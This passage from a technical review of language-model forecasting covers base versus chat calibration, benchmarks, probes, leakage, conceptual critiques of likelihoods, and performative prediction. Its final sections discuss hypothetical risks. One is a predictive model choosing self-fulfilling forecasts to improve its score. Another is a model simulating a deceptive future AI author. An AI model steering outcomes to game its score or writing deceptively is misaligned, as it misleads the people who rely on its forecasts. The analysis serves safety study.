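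Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised confidence on exam questions for all six of their model pairs. If post-training makes models hedge their forecasts, it must affect written forecasts differently from exam answers. That is possible, but none of these studies compares the same model's forecasts before and after post-training.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

The best controlled comparison of base and chat models concerns made-up epidemics. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave Llama 3.1 models 60 daily case counts from the rising phase of a simulated epidemic and had them continue the series. In every series, an intervention later brought cases down. The researchers sampled ten continuations for each of 100 series and scored them with the continuous ranked probability score,

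$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so lower is better. As a control, they used 100 series with steady linear growth. The median scores for forecasts 210 days ahead were:

| Series and model size | Base | Chat | Series where the chat model's score was at least ten times worse |
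|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 70B | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemic, 405B | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Linear growth, 70B | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Linear growth, 405B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

The chat models continued the exponential growth more aggressively than the base models, sometimes to absurd numbers. The two versions had similar scores at 16 days ahead, and the difference appeared only in longer forecasts. The larger base model also had a higher median error than the smaller one.

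The two versions received identical prompts, so the difference comes from post-training. Merrill and colleagues can't tell which part of post-training caused it because Meta doesn't release the intermediate models. The prompts were also bare lists of numbers without a chat template, a format that suits a base model better than a chat model. The experiment therefore shows that post-training can make a model worse at continuing a series, but it doesn't show that a chat model would do worse if asked for a forecast in words. Merrill and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which chat versions of Llama 2 also did worse than the base models on numerical series.

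They also found that more capable chat models gave worse forecasts of such epidemics when asked for percentiles. Across 27 models, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62, but it was positive when growth was linear. For a simulated strategy game, more capable models also gave worse long-range forecasts of quantities, even though they did better on yes-or-no questions. Most forecasting benchmarks use only yes-or-no questions, so they would miss any damage that post-training does to forecasts of extreme outcomes.

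### Where forecasting stands in late 2026

ForecastBench is the main benchmark for comparing AI with expert human forecasters. Its founding paper, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), describes a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. At first, experts clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the lead of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

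*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The latest models have answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse on these questions than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. A good score on these questions may require little more than copying the market price.

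Professional forecasters may still be slightly ahead on Metaculus. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate by Metaculus that building forecasting software around a model improves its forecasts as much as nine months of model progress. Extrapolating from this, it puts the best AI systems at about 31 points and the top professionals at 36. These comparisons involve chat models and systems built on them, so they show that post-trained models can forecast well, but they don't show whether post-training helped.

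Models forecast much worse without search or a market price. Li and colleagues gave six chat models from 2024 and 2025 only the text of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the later half of the questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer and more expensive ones did no better than the others. A constant forecast at the average outcome would have scored 0.216. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, not significantly better than the constant forecast, and the 7B version scored 0.234, which was worse. Forecasts from a base model given no added information should be compared with results like these, not with the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard.

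### Models trained on resolved outcomes

Developers can also train a model directly on forecasting questions that have resolved. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the reward can be a proper score such as the negative Brier score, which favours good probability estimates over mere confidence.

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), training on outcomes improved the Brier score of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 0.221 to 0.200. A control version trained on random outcomes scored 0.214, so about a third of the gain did not come from learning about real events. The share of forecasts below 5% rose from 21% to 36%, which is consistent with the original model hedging, at least about unlikely events.

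*Future-as-Label* (2026) used the log score as the reward, and its model had better Brier scores and calibration than a much larger model with 235 billion parameters. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 questions to search and forecast. The model's calibration error fell from 0.099 to 0.065 with access to the market price, and from 0.170 to 0.103 with neither the price nor search. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve calibration if the reward is a proper score. These projects all started from post-trained models, so they don't show whether a base model would be a better starting point.

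### Probing a forecaster's internal activations

A model's internal activations may also contain better information about its chance of being right than its written output does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model post-trained for forecasting. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the model's answer would be right.

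On 3,020 test answers, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The model was overconfident when its stated probability was above 50%. For example, answers with a stated probability of 93% were correct 70% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from two other sources, but by a smaller margin. Probes also reduced ECE for two general-purpose chat models, from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102.

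For the forecasting model, though, the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. The probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated probabilities were uncorrected. Correcting them with the same data might have removed most of the difference. In a separate test on maths problems, corrected stated probabilities from a model trained for calibration had a lower ECE than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143.

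For the two general-purpose models, the probes also ranked answers better, with AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.78 compared with 0.67 and 0.69. One of these gains was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed cases where the model's answer could be read from its reasoning. Still, these results suggest that access to a chat model's activations and a record of outcomes may be enough to get calibrated forecasts without the base model.

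### What search and reasoning add

A single likelihood reading draws only on the model's training and the prompt, while search adds recent information. When Halawi and colleagues gave their chat model news articles, its Brier score improved from 0.206 to 0.186. Fine-tuning lowered it to 0.179, while the human crowd scored 0.149. Sarfati and colleagues found that their forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, but on only 26% to 33% when they didn't. This gap may be partly because events already in the news are easier to predict.

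Some models use search results poorly. In *Hindcast* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B with search corrected 64 wrong predictions about market outcomes, but got 91 others wrong that it had got right without it. Its Brier score still improved, from 0.250 to 0.230, because its forecasts moved closer to 50%. Another small model got worse on both accuracy and Brier score, probably because its long reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

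Written reasoning seems to add less than search. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without reasoning. It gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, and its stated confidence was almost the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In Halawi and colleagues' tests without search, GPT-4 scored 0.208 when asked directly and 0.209 when told to reason step by step, and Llama 2 13B did worse with reasoning. But reasoning also helps a system decide what to search for, and experiments that supply the articles in advance can't measure that benefit.

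This suggests that a lack of news limits a base model's likelihood readings more than a lack of reasoning does. A forecaster could put news articles in the base model's prompt, but Halawi et al. and Sarfati et al. tried this only with post-trained models.

### Leaked outcomes and unclear dates

Testing a model on past events is faster than waiting for new ones, but the answers may leak into the test, for example when a search engine returns articles written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI matches superforecasters, notes that *AIA Forecaster* found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. Its system scored 0.108 in that test, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters, a gap small enough that even a few leaks could matter.

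Search dates can also leak information about answers. A question on whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023 resolved on 20 April, when the rocket lifted off. Such questions resolve early only if the event happens, so choosing search dates by counting back from the resolution date would reveal something about the outcome. Halawi and colleagues avoided this by basing the dates on each question's planned closing date.

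A model may have seen the outcome in training, and developers don't always say when its training data end. Li and colleagues counted questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as past the training cutoff of all four Claude models, but they list later cutoffs for three of them, the latest being January 2026. The Claude models' scores differed by only about 0.03 between the earlier and later questions, so memorized outcomes may not have helped much, but the later questions don't reliably rule them out. Li and colleagues also cite research showing that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reproduce real ignorance. In comparisons of base and chat models, the chat model may also know about events that the base model has never seen, because post-training may use newer text than pretraining.

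Base models may also be unsure of today's date. A chat model will usually accept a prompt that says what day it is. To a base model, a question is part of a document that someone could have written at any time, and its probability is an average over the possible dates $d$:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_d P(d \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{prompt}, d).$$

Suppose a forecaster asks in March whether a bill will pass by the end of June, and the right probability is 30%. Suppose also that the base model assigns a 70% probability to the text being from March and 30% to its being from late June. By late June such bills have usually passed or come close, so the right probability would be 90%. The model's forecast will be the weighted average of the two, 48%. The model could be perfectly calibrated on documents of unknown date and still give the wrong forecast for March.

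A base model has seen no text from after its training cutoff, so it may treat an undated question about next year's election as a question about a past one. Adding a date to the prompt should help, but the model could still treat the text as written later, because a later article or quiz could quote the question with its original date. Another approach is to have the model continue a news report presented as written after the event, which makes the date clear. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, chat models forecast worse when asked to tell a story about the future than when asked directly. That may not apply to base models, since they are trained to continue documents.

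## Conceptual analysis: what a raw likelihood is a probability of

Base models learn to continue documents, so their likelihoods are probabilities of text. These can serve as probabilities of events only if the text tracks the events closely enough. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that it usually doesn't. They recommend asking the model to state the probability of an event, a method they call *second-order prediction*. Their argument is conceptual and draws on other people's experiments.

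### Three targets for one coin

Wagner and Abend's main example is a coin that lands heads more than half the time. They don't give an exact figure, so suppose it is 60%. A user could want the model to continue a text about the coin as people would, to give the answer most likely to be right, or to say how likely heads is.

The first target depends on what people write. Suppose half of all texts about this coin report real tosses accurately, and the other half are invented examples in which the coin lands heads 90% of the time. A perfect text predictor would then give "heads" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 75%. Such a bias towards heads is realistic, since Wagner and Abend cite a study in which language models favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

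For the second target, the model should always answer "heads", which is right 60% of the time. If it instead matched the coin's probabilities, answering "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40%, it would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

For the third target, the model should write "60%". The probability is now in the content of the text, and the likelihood of the string "60%" can be close to 1.

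| Target | Ideal output | Likelihood of that output |
|---|---|---|
| How people continue the text | "heads" or "tails" | 75% for "heads" |
| Which answer is best | "heads" | 100% |
| How likely the event is | "60%" | Close to 100% |

Pretraining optimizes the model for the first target, and rewarding right answers optimizes it for the second. The likelihood of "heads" would equal the chance of heads if every text were an accurate report of a real toss and people reported every toss. Real text does not meet these conditions, for several reasons.

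### Several wordings of one answer

A language model divides an answer's probability among its possible wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) showed that this can change which answer a model seems to prefer. One question in the paper asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "Bathtub", which isn't listed. On a question about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" higher when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

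Their remedy is to divide the likelihood of an answer $y$ to question $x$ by its likelihood after a generic prompt, such as "the answer is:":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{generic}})}.$$

A rare wording has a low likelihood in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, scoring answers this way raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a science test. On ARC-Easy, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. The score may help to choose an answer, but it is a ratio that can exceed 1, so it doesn't give the probability that the answer is right.

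Holtzman and colleagues also tried removing the competition between wordings altogether, by reversing the order and scoring the same text after each answer. As a reason why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less likely, though it explains the closure just as well. When they scored "the bar closed" after each reason instead, the log-likelihood was about −12 both times. Across the whole set of such questions, reversing the order raised accuracy for four of eight model sizes, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. This only weakly supports their conclusion that competition between wordings is the main reason plain likelihoods do worse.

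*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition can't affect the model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. Suppose the leading options have 50% and 30%, and unlisted strings have 10%. The first option wins whichever answer the unlisted strings belong to, but its probability could be anywhere from 50% to 60%, depending on how many of them are wordings of that option. Base models often fail to meet this condition. In the marble experiment by Lovering and colleagues, the base model that put the most probability on the two colours still left 46% on other continuations.

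Grouping sampled answers by meaning combines the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. Wagner and Abend accept that this handles simple cases, but ask where a string like "probably heads" belongs. A long answer may also describe several events, so that no single grouping is obviously right.

### What people leave out

Grouping can't recover statements that nobody wrote. People tend to report the unusual and omit the obvious, a pattern called *reporting bias*. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models leaned towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana.

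Let $r(y)$ be the chance that a writer mentions $y$ when $y$ is true. Among texts that mention one of the possibilities, the share mentioning $y$ is

$$P(\text{text says } y) = \frac{P(y)\,r(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,r(y')}.$$

Suppose 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and writers mention the colour of 2% of yellow bananas and 30% of green ones. Green then accounts for 0.030/(0.018 + 0.030) = 62.5% of the colour mentions. More training data would bring the model closer to 62.5%, because that is the right prediction of what people write.

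In log-odds, the bias adds $\ln(0.30/0.02) \approx 2.7$ in favour of green. Like the fixed bonus from reward training, this moves a probability across 50%, so temperature scaling can't undo it. A base model's probabilities for events can therefore be distorted without any post-training. Similar distortions are likely wherever news coverage is selective, as with plane crashes, which newspapers report much more reliably than safe landings.

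The size of the bias depends on the prompt. People completing "On the table was a" tend to add a detail worth mentioning. A quiz question about the usual colour of ripe bananas should reduce the bias, because people who answer it give the general fact and write "yellow".

### What people get wrong

Text also contains false beliefs. Wagner and Abend use figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which about 10% thought the Earth was flat and another 10% were unsure. A model that reproduced these shares would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Its output would accurately simulate survey answers, but it would be absurd to read it as the probability that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend add that text isn't a good survey, because it overrepresents some views and nobody has weighted the sample.

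Kalai and colleagues also attribute some of the falsehoods in base models to errors in the training text. They note that post-training reduces some of these falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On a question with a popular wrong answer, the chat model's probabilities may therefore be more useful than the base model's, even if they are too extreme.

The share of people who give an answer can also understate the probability that the answer is right. Suppose each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. About 60% of their answers will be right, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that reproduces the 60% predicts the text accurately but understates how strong the evidence is. This reasoning requires people's mistakes to be independent. If they share a misconception, the majority may be wrong.

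### Who seems to be writing

Wagner and Abend treat a text as the work of a speaker whose beliefs and aims the prompt partly reveals. The prompts in the table are about the same 60% coin, end with "Ana says that the coin landed on", and differ only in what they say about Ana. The likelihoods are those a perfect text predictor would give, derived from Wagner and Abend's cases, not measured on a real model.

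| What the prompt says about Ana | Likelihood of "heads" |
|---|---|
| She saw the toss and always reports the result | 60% |
| She saw the toss, but reports tails only half the time and otherwise says nothing | 75% |
| She didn't see the toss and wants to guess right | 100% |
| She didn't see the toss and guesses heads 60% of the time | 60% |

If the prompt doesn't describe Ana, the model has to average over the possible speakers, just as it averages over the possible dates of an undated question. If she is equally likely to be the reliable witness or the person trying to guess right, the likelihood is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80%, even though nothing about the coin has changed. The same problem arises with documents, since the likely continuation of a question about whether a bill will pass may differ between a campaign leaflet and a news agency report.

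Solved examples in a prompt also help to identify the speaker. Wagner and Abend point out that such examples make the model more likely to answer as the examples do. If all the examples are right, the prompt looks like part of a quiz with an answer key written by someone who knew the answers. As with the reliable witness in the table, the likelihood of "Jefferson" is then the model's probability that the key says Jefferson, and so also its probability that Jefferson is the right answer.

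When the question is about next year's election, the same format implies that someone wrote the answer key after the vote. If the model treats the document that way, the likelihood could be a forecast of the result. If it treats the document as a collection of pundits' guesses, it will predict those guesses instead.

### Why a calibrated text model produces falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated text model must produce some falsehoods even if all its training text is true. Kalai and Vempala's example is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. No rule determines who ate what, so a model can't work out facts of this kind that it hasn't read. Kalai and colleagues later extended the theorem to questions and "I don't know" answers.

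The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of new observations that will be of a kind not seen before is close to the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If half of the lunches in the training text appear only once, about half of the lunches in fresh text will be absent from the training text. About half of the lunch sentences a calibrated model generates must then also describe lunches absent from its training text. The model has no information about which of these took place, and almost every combination of person, food, place and day is false, so nearly all of those sentences will be false.

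In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{falsehood rate} \ge M - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents and $M$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. With $M = 0.5$, a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for each fact and no miscalibration, the falsehood rate is at least 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%. The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact and that no unseen claim stands out as more likely than the others. Real text is messier, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this could lower the minimum rate.

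The theorem doesn't imply that all falsehoods are inevitable. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. They may do so because they are too small to remember every title, for example.

These falsehoods are consistent with good calibration, because the model isn't confident in any of them. If a model has no information about a person's birthday, it can give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Whichever date it writes will be wrong 99.7% of the time, as those probabilities imply. The problem is drawing one of these dates at random and presenting it as a fact. A reader who looked at the probabilities would see that the date was a guess. So although the theorem is a reason not to let a base model write biographies, it doesn't justify ignoring the model's likelihoods.

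Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability appear in natural text with that same probability, on average. This is different from being right 70% of the time at 70% confidence. Every fact in their training text is true, yet each has a small probability, and Einstein's birthday has a higher probability than a private person's because more people write about it. Without a question to fix the topic, the likelihood of a statement mostly measures how often people make it. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over facts because calibration over tokens is too weak. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated on tokens but still produced mostly gibberish.

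Kalai and Vempala treat calibration as a result of good text prediction and conclude that post-training may have to give up some calibration to reduce falsehoods. Wagner and Abend list their theorem among work that assumes a model's output probabilities should be calibrated, which is not quite fair.

### Is overconfidence a category error?

Many researchers call a chat model miscalibrated when its likelihoods exceed its accuracy. Wagner and Abend consider this a category error, because a model meant to answer correctly should assign all its probability to its best guess. Suppose its best guess at a date of birth is, by the model's estimate, only 30% likely to be right. It should still give that date every time, so its likelihood would be 100% and its accuracy on such questions 30%, without either number being wrong.

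The argument is right about the incentive, as the earlier example of a one-point reward showed, and it correctly predicts the usual direction of the error. But if chat models always put all their probability on one answer, every answer they gave would have a likelihood of 100% and the likelihoods would be useless for ranking. Plaut and colleagues found that the likelihoods of the more accurate chat models do help to rank answers, so they still reflect some of the models' uncertainty, though in distorted form.

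Chat models can also be nearly certain of the wrong guess. In the marble experiment, GPT-4o was nearly certain of red, as Wagner and Abend would expect, since red was the slightly better guess. But GPT-4o mini was nearly certain of purple when most of the marbles were white, which is a mistake under any of the three targets. The chat models were also instructed to match the odds, so putting nearly all the probability on the best guess did not follow their instructions.

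Wagner and Abend recommend using the probabilities that a model states. They concede that these are often poorly calibrated, but they blame the model's knowledge or reasoning rather than the training objective, and they expect post-training to improve them. This is too generous to current objectives, because Leng and colleagues found that reward models favor high stated confidence. A chat model that is right 70% of the time when it states "95%" is making an error by Wagner and Abend's own standard.

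The strongest evidence against a general ban on likelihoods comes from base models. Nearly all those that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated when they answered questions directly after seeing solved examples. Wagner and Abend class such prompts as response prediction, in which the ideal model puts all its probability on its best guess, but the base models didn't do this. The answer-key interpretation explains their calibration better. On this interpretation, the model is predicting what a well-informed author wrote, and its likelihoods reflect how much it knows about the answer.

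On short factual questions, a base model's likelihood for an answer, summed over the answer's different wordings, can be a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right. If post-training replaces that estimate with near-certainty, anyone who uses the likelihood to decide which answers to check loses information, though someone who only wants the answer does not lose anything.

Grouping by meaning corrects only for wording, not for reporting bias, misconceptions or the implied author, which matter more for events than for trivia. The census results fit Wagner and Abend's warning better than the trivia results do, because in the census experiment chat models' stated numbers were better calibrated than base models' likelihoods. But the experiment didn't test which of these gaps between text and world was responsible for the difference.

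### Measuring likelihoods or asking the model

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. One way to test what a model has learned about language, which is what they wanted to know, is to give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Another is to quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. They say that a model that answers this question perfectly should give the same probabilities both ways.

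They tested six models on four tasks, comparing direct likelihoods with three kinds of question:

- In the first task, the model predicted the last word of a sentence.
- In the second, it chose the more plausible of two endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview".
- The other two tasks used pairs like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model judged the sentences one at a time in one task and side by side in the other.

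Direct likelihoods nearly always did best. The model's answers agreed less with its likelihoods as the questions became less like plain text prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

Wagner and Abend reply that the two prompts have different right answers. Suppose "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet" 70% of the time. A perfect text predictor would give "are" a probability of 70%, but a model asked for the most likely word should say "are" with a probability close to 100%. The difference is therefore not a sign of a defect.

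They are right about the probabilities, and their reply applies to Hu and Levy's first task, which scored models by the log-probability of the actual next word. An ideal guesser would score badly whenever that word wasn't the most common one. The reply doesn't apply to the other three tasks, which measured how often the model favoured the right option. An ideal guesser should do at least as well on those as the direct method, because always giving the best guess can only help accuracy. Where models did worse when asked, they failed to use information in their likelihoods.

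Hu and Levy's questions were also about language. Whether people write "are" or "is" after "keys" is a fact about text, so a model's probabilities for text apply to it directly. Their results support using likelihoods to measure what a model has learned about text, but they don't show which method gives better probabilities of events.

Hu and Levy's experiment doesn't compare base models with chat models either. Five of the six models had some instruction tuning or other post-training, and none was a chat model, because OpenAI's interface didn't provide token probabilities for chat models. Solved examples might have helped the models answer, but the prompts contained none. Current chat models' answers may reflect what they have learned much more accurately, but checking this requires access to their likelihoods. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped providing the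 probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of the models that still offered them.

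## Theory of feedback: probabilities that do not account for their own use

A base model learns its likelihoods from text that people wrote before the model existed, so none of the events in that text happened because someone acted on the model's forecast. If publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event, even a perfectly calibrated base model can give a probability that becomes wrong once people read it.

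Take a bank with nervous depositors. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast, and becomes

$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

once a newspaper publishes a forecast of $p$. A base model that has learned how often such banks suffer runs gives 0.1. If the newspaper prints that number, some depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 0.18. Printing 0.18 instead would raise it to 0.244. The only forecast that comes true when printed is 0.5, the solution of $p = 0.1 + 0.8p$.

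An investor who keeps the forecast private can still rely on the 10%. Past text also contains feedback, since it includes runs that followed newspaper warnings. The 10% may therefore include the usual effect of press coverage, but it can't include the effect of publishing this forecast.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Such predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. A lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that recommends a fast route can send so many drivers there that the route becomes slow. Some US school districts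 predict which students may not graduate so that they can help them, and a prediction may turn out wrong because the help worked.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of feedback made economic forecasting impossible. Three other scholars replied in 1954 that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. For a probability, $f(0)$ can't be below 0 and $f(1)$ can't be above 1, so a continuous curve must meet the line $f(p) = p$. Without continuity, there may be no such forecast. For example, if all drivers take a road when the forecast chance of a jam is below 50%, and all avoid it otherwise, no forecast can come true.

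There may also be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a different curve for a bank run:

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
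| 1.0 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once printed, because the bank's chance of failure then matches the forecast. The 10% and 90% forecasts also have the same expected Brier score, so the newspaper can't choose between them on accuracy alone, although printing 10% leaves the bank fairly safe and printing 90% probably destroys it. If the newspaper repeatedly prints a forecast and then updates it to the resulting chance of failure, the forecast will end up at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%.

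Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who can publish many forecasts and observe the results can always learn to be calibrated, no matter how people react. The method works even for the drivers above, because it can choose at random among several forecasts. It doesn't help with a single bank, and the calibrated forecasts it finds can be the least accurate available. With the first curve, for example, always printing 50% is perfectly calibrated but has the worst expected Brier score of any forecast.

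### When a proper score rewards a false report

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues call a report honest if the forecaster still believes it after making it. On the first curve, the only honest report is 0.5, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. Reporting 0.1 improves the expected score to 0.154, and reporting 0 or 1 improves it to 0.10. Proper scores are better on average when the outcome is nearly certain, so a forecaster can gain by making it more certain. On the second curve, the forecaster scores best by reporting that a run is certain.

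We can separate the two incentives. For a small increase in the report $p$, the expected Brier score changes at the rate

$$2\bigl(p - f(p)\bigr) + f'(p)(1 - 2p).$$

The first term is zero if the report is honest, but the second, which comes from the change in the outcome, usually is not. Suppose $f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p$, so that the forecast has only a quarter of the influence it had in the first example. The honest report is 0.70, but the one that scores best is about 0.767. That report makes the true chance about 0.713, so it is off by more than five percentage points.

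Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some reaction under which the only honest report doesn't get the best score. If the reaction is a randomly drawn smooth curve, then under fairly mild assumptions a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never honest. In their simulations of 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. The reactions were artificial, so we can't infer from this how large the error would be for real forecasts.

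For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as one likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the rule must penalise the same error far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might be accurate near two thirds and inaccurate near one half. If several forecasts would come true, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

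### Ignoring influence and exploiting it

These results are about a forecaster that seeks the best score and accounts for its own influence. A base model may do neither. Pretraining moves the model's probabilities towards the text and treats the text as fixed, so it follows only the first term of the formula above. Such a model would give 10% for the bank. That number would be wrong after publication, but the model wouldn't be steering events towards any outcome.

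A base model may not keep ignoring the influence of its own forecasts. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out, the model's forecasts never affected its training text, so training gives it no reason either to account for that influence or to ignore it. But the text includes people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and a capable model could apply the same reasoning to itself. It might then look for a forecast that stays true after publication, and there may be several.

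The report's example is a model that predicts stock prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. The shareholders might all prefer a rise, but each does better by selling early. A model that chose the most accurate of several self-fulfilling forecasts would favour the most predictable future, which need not be good for people.

Exploiting influence in this way requires more than a world model that includes the forecast. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways it could arise:

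- The model might search through possible forecasts internally and pick the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or customers might keep the models with the best records, some of which did well by influencing outcomes.
- A model trained only on past data might start using its influence once it is deployed and knows that it has some.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment of their parameters.

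These are arguments about what could happen, not observations of a base model. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts would be a more direct cause, because it rewards anything that improves the score, including changing the outcome. The forecasting models described earlier that learned from resolved questions could not affect the outcomes, which were already settled.

### Predicting what other AI systems will write

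*Conditioning Predictive Models* also warns about text from other AI systems. A base model asked about the future has to predict future documents, and AI systems may write many of them. This is a special case of the implied-author problem, with the added danger that the author may be trying to deceive the reader.

Asking for unusually good work makes an AI author more likely. An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by two exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. If AI systems write 10% of the documents on a subject, and 20% of their documents are outstanding compared with 0.5% of people's, then AI systems write about 82% of the outstanding documents. A user who asks the model for a brilliant future report on AI safety may therefore get its prediction of what an AI system would write. If the model predicts that such a system would be deceptive,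 the report could be harmful even if the model itself has no deceptive aims.

Some early evidence that models consider AI authorship came from OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". However, that model had received post-training, which may have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI. The danger from a deceptive author is greatest in long documents that people then rely on. A single yes-or-no likelihood gives such an author much less room to mislead, but it could still reflect what AI systems will write about an event rather than what will happen.

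### Forecasts that allow for their use

The simplest remedy is to ask for the probability in a world where nobody reads the answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a version in which people commit to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator gives a certain result, and the model forecasts what would happen in that case. This removes the feedback from that forecast, but not from other AI systems that make the same prediction for people who do read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes the more basic objection that someone who asks for a forecast is going to read it, so the answer describes the wrong world. In the bank example, the answer would be the original 10%.

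Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. A regulator could ask how likely a bank run is if the state guarantees deposits, and how likely it is if it doesn't. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the regulator's response, each conditional forecast can be right whatever the regulator does.

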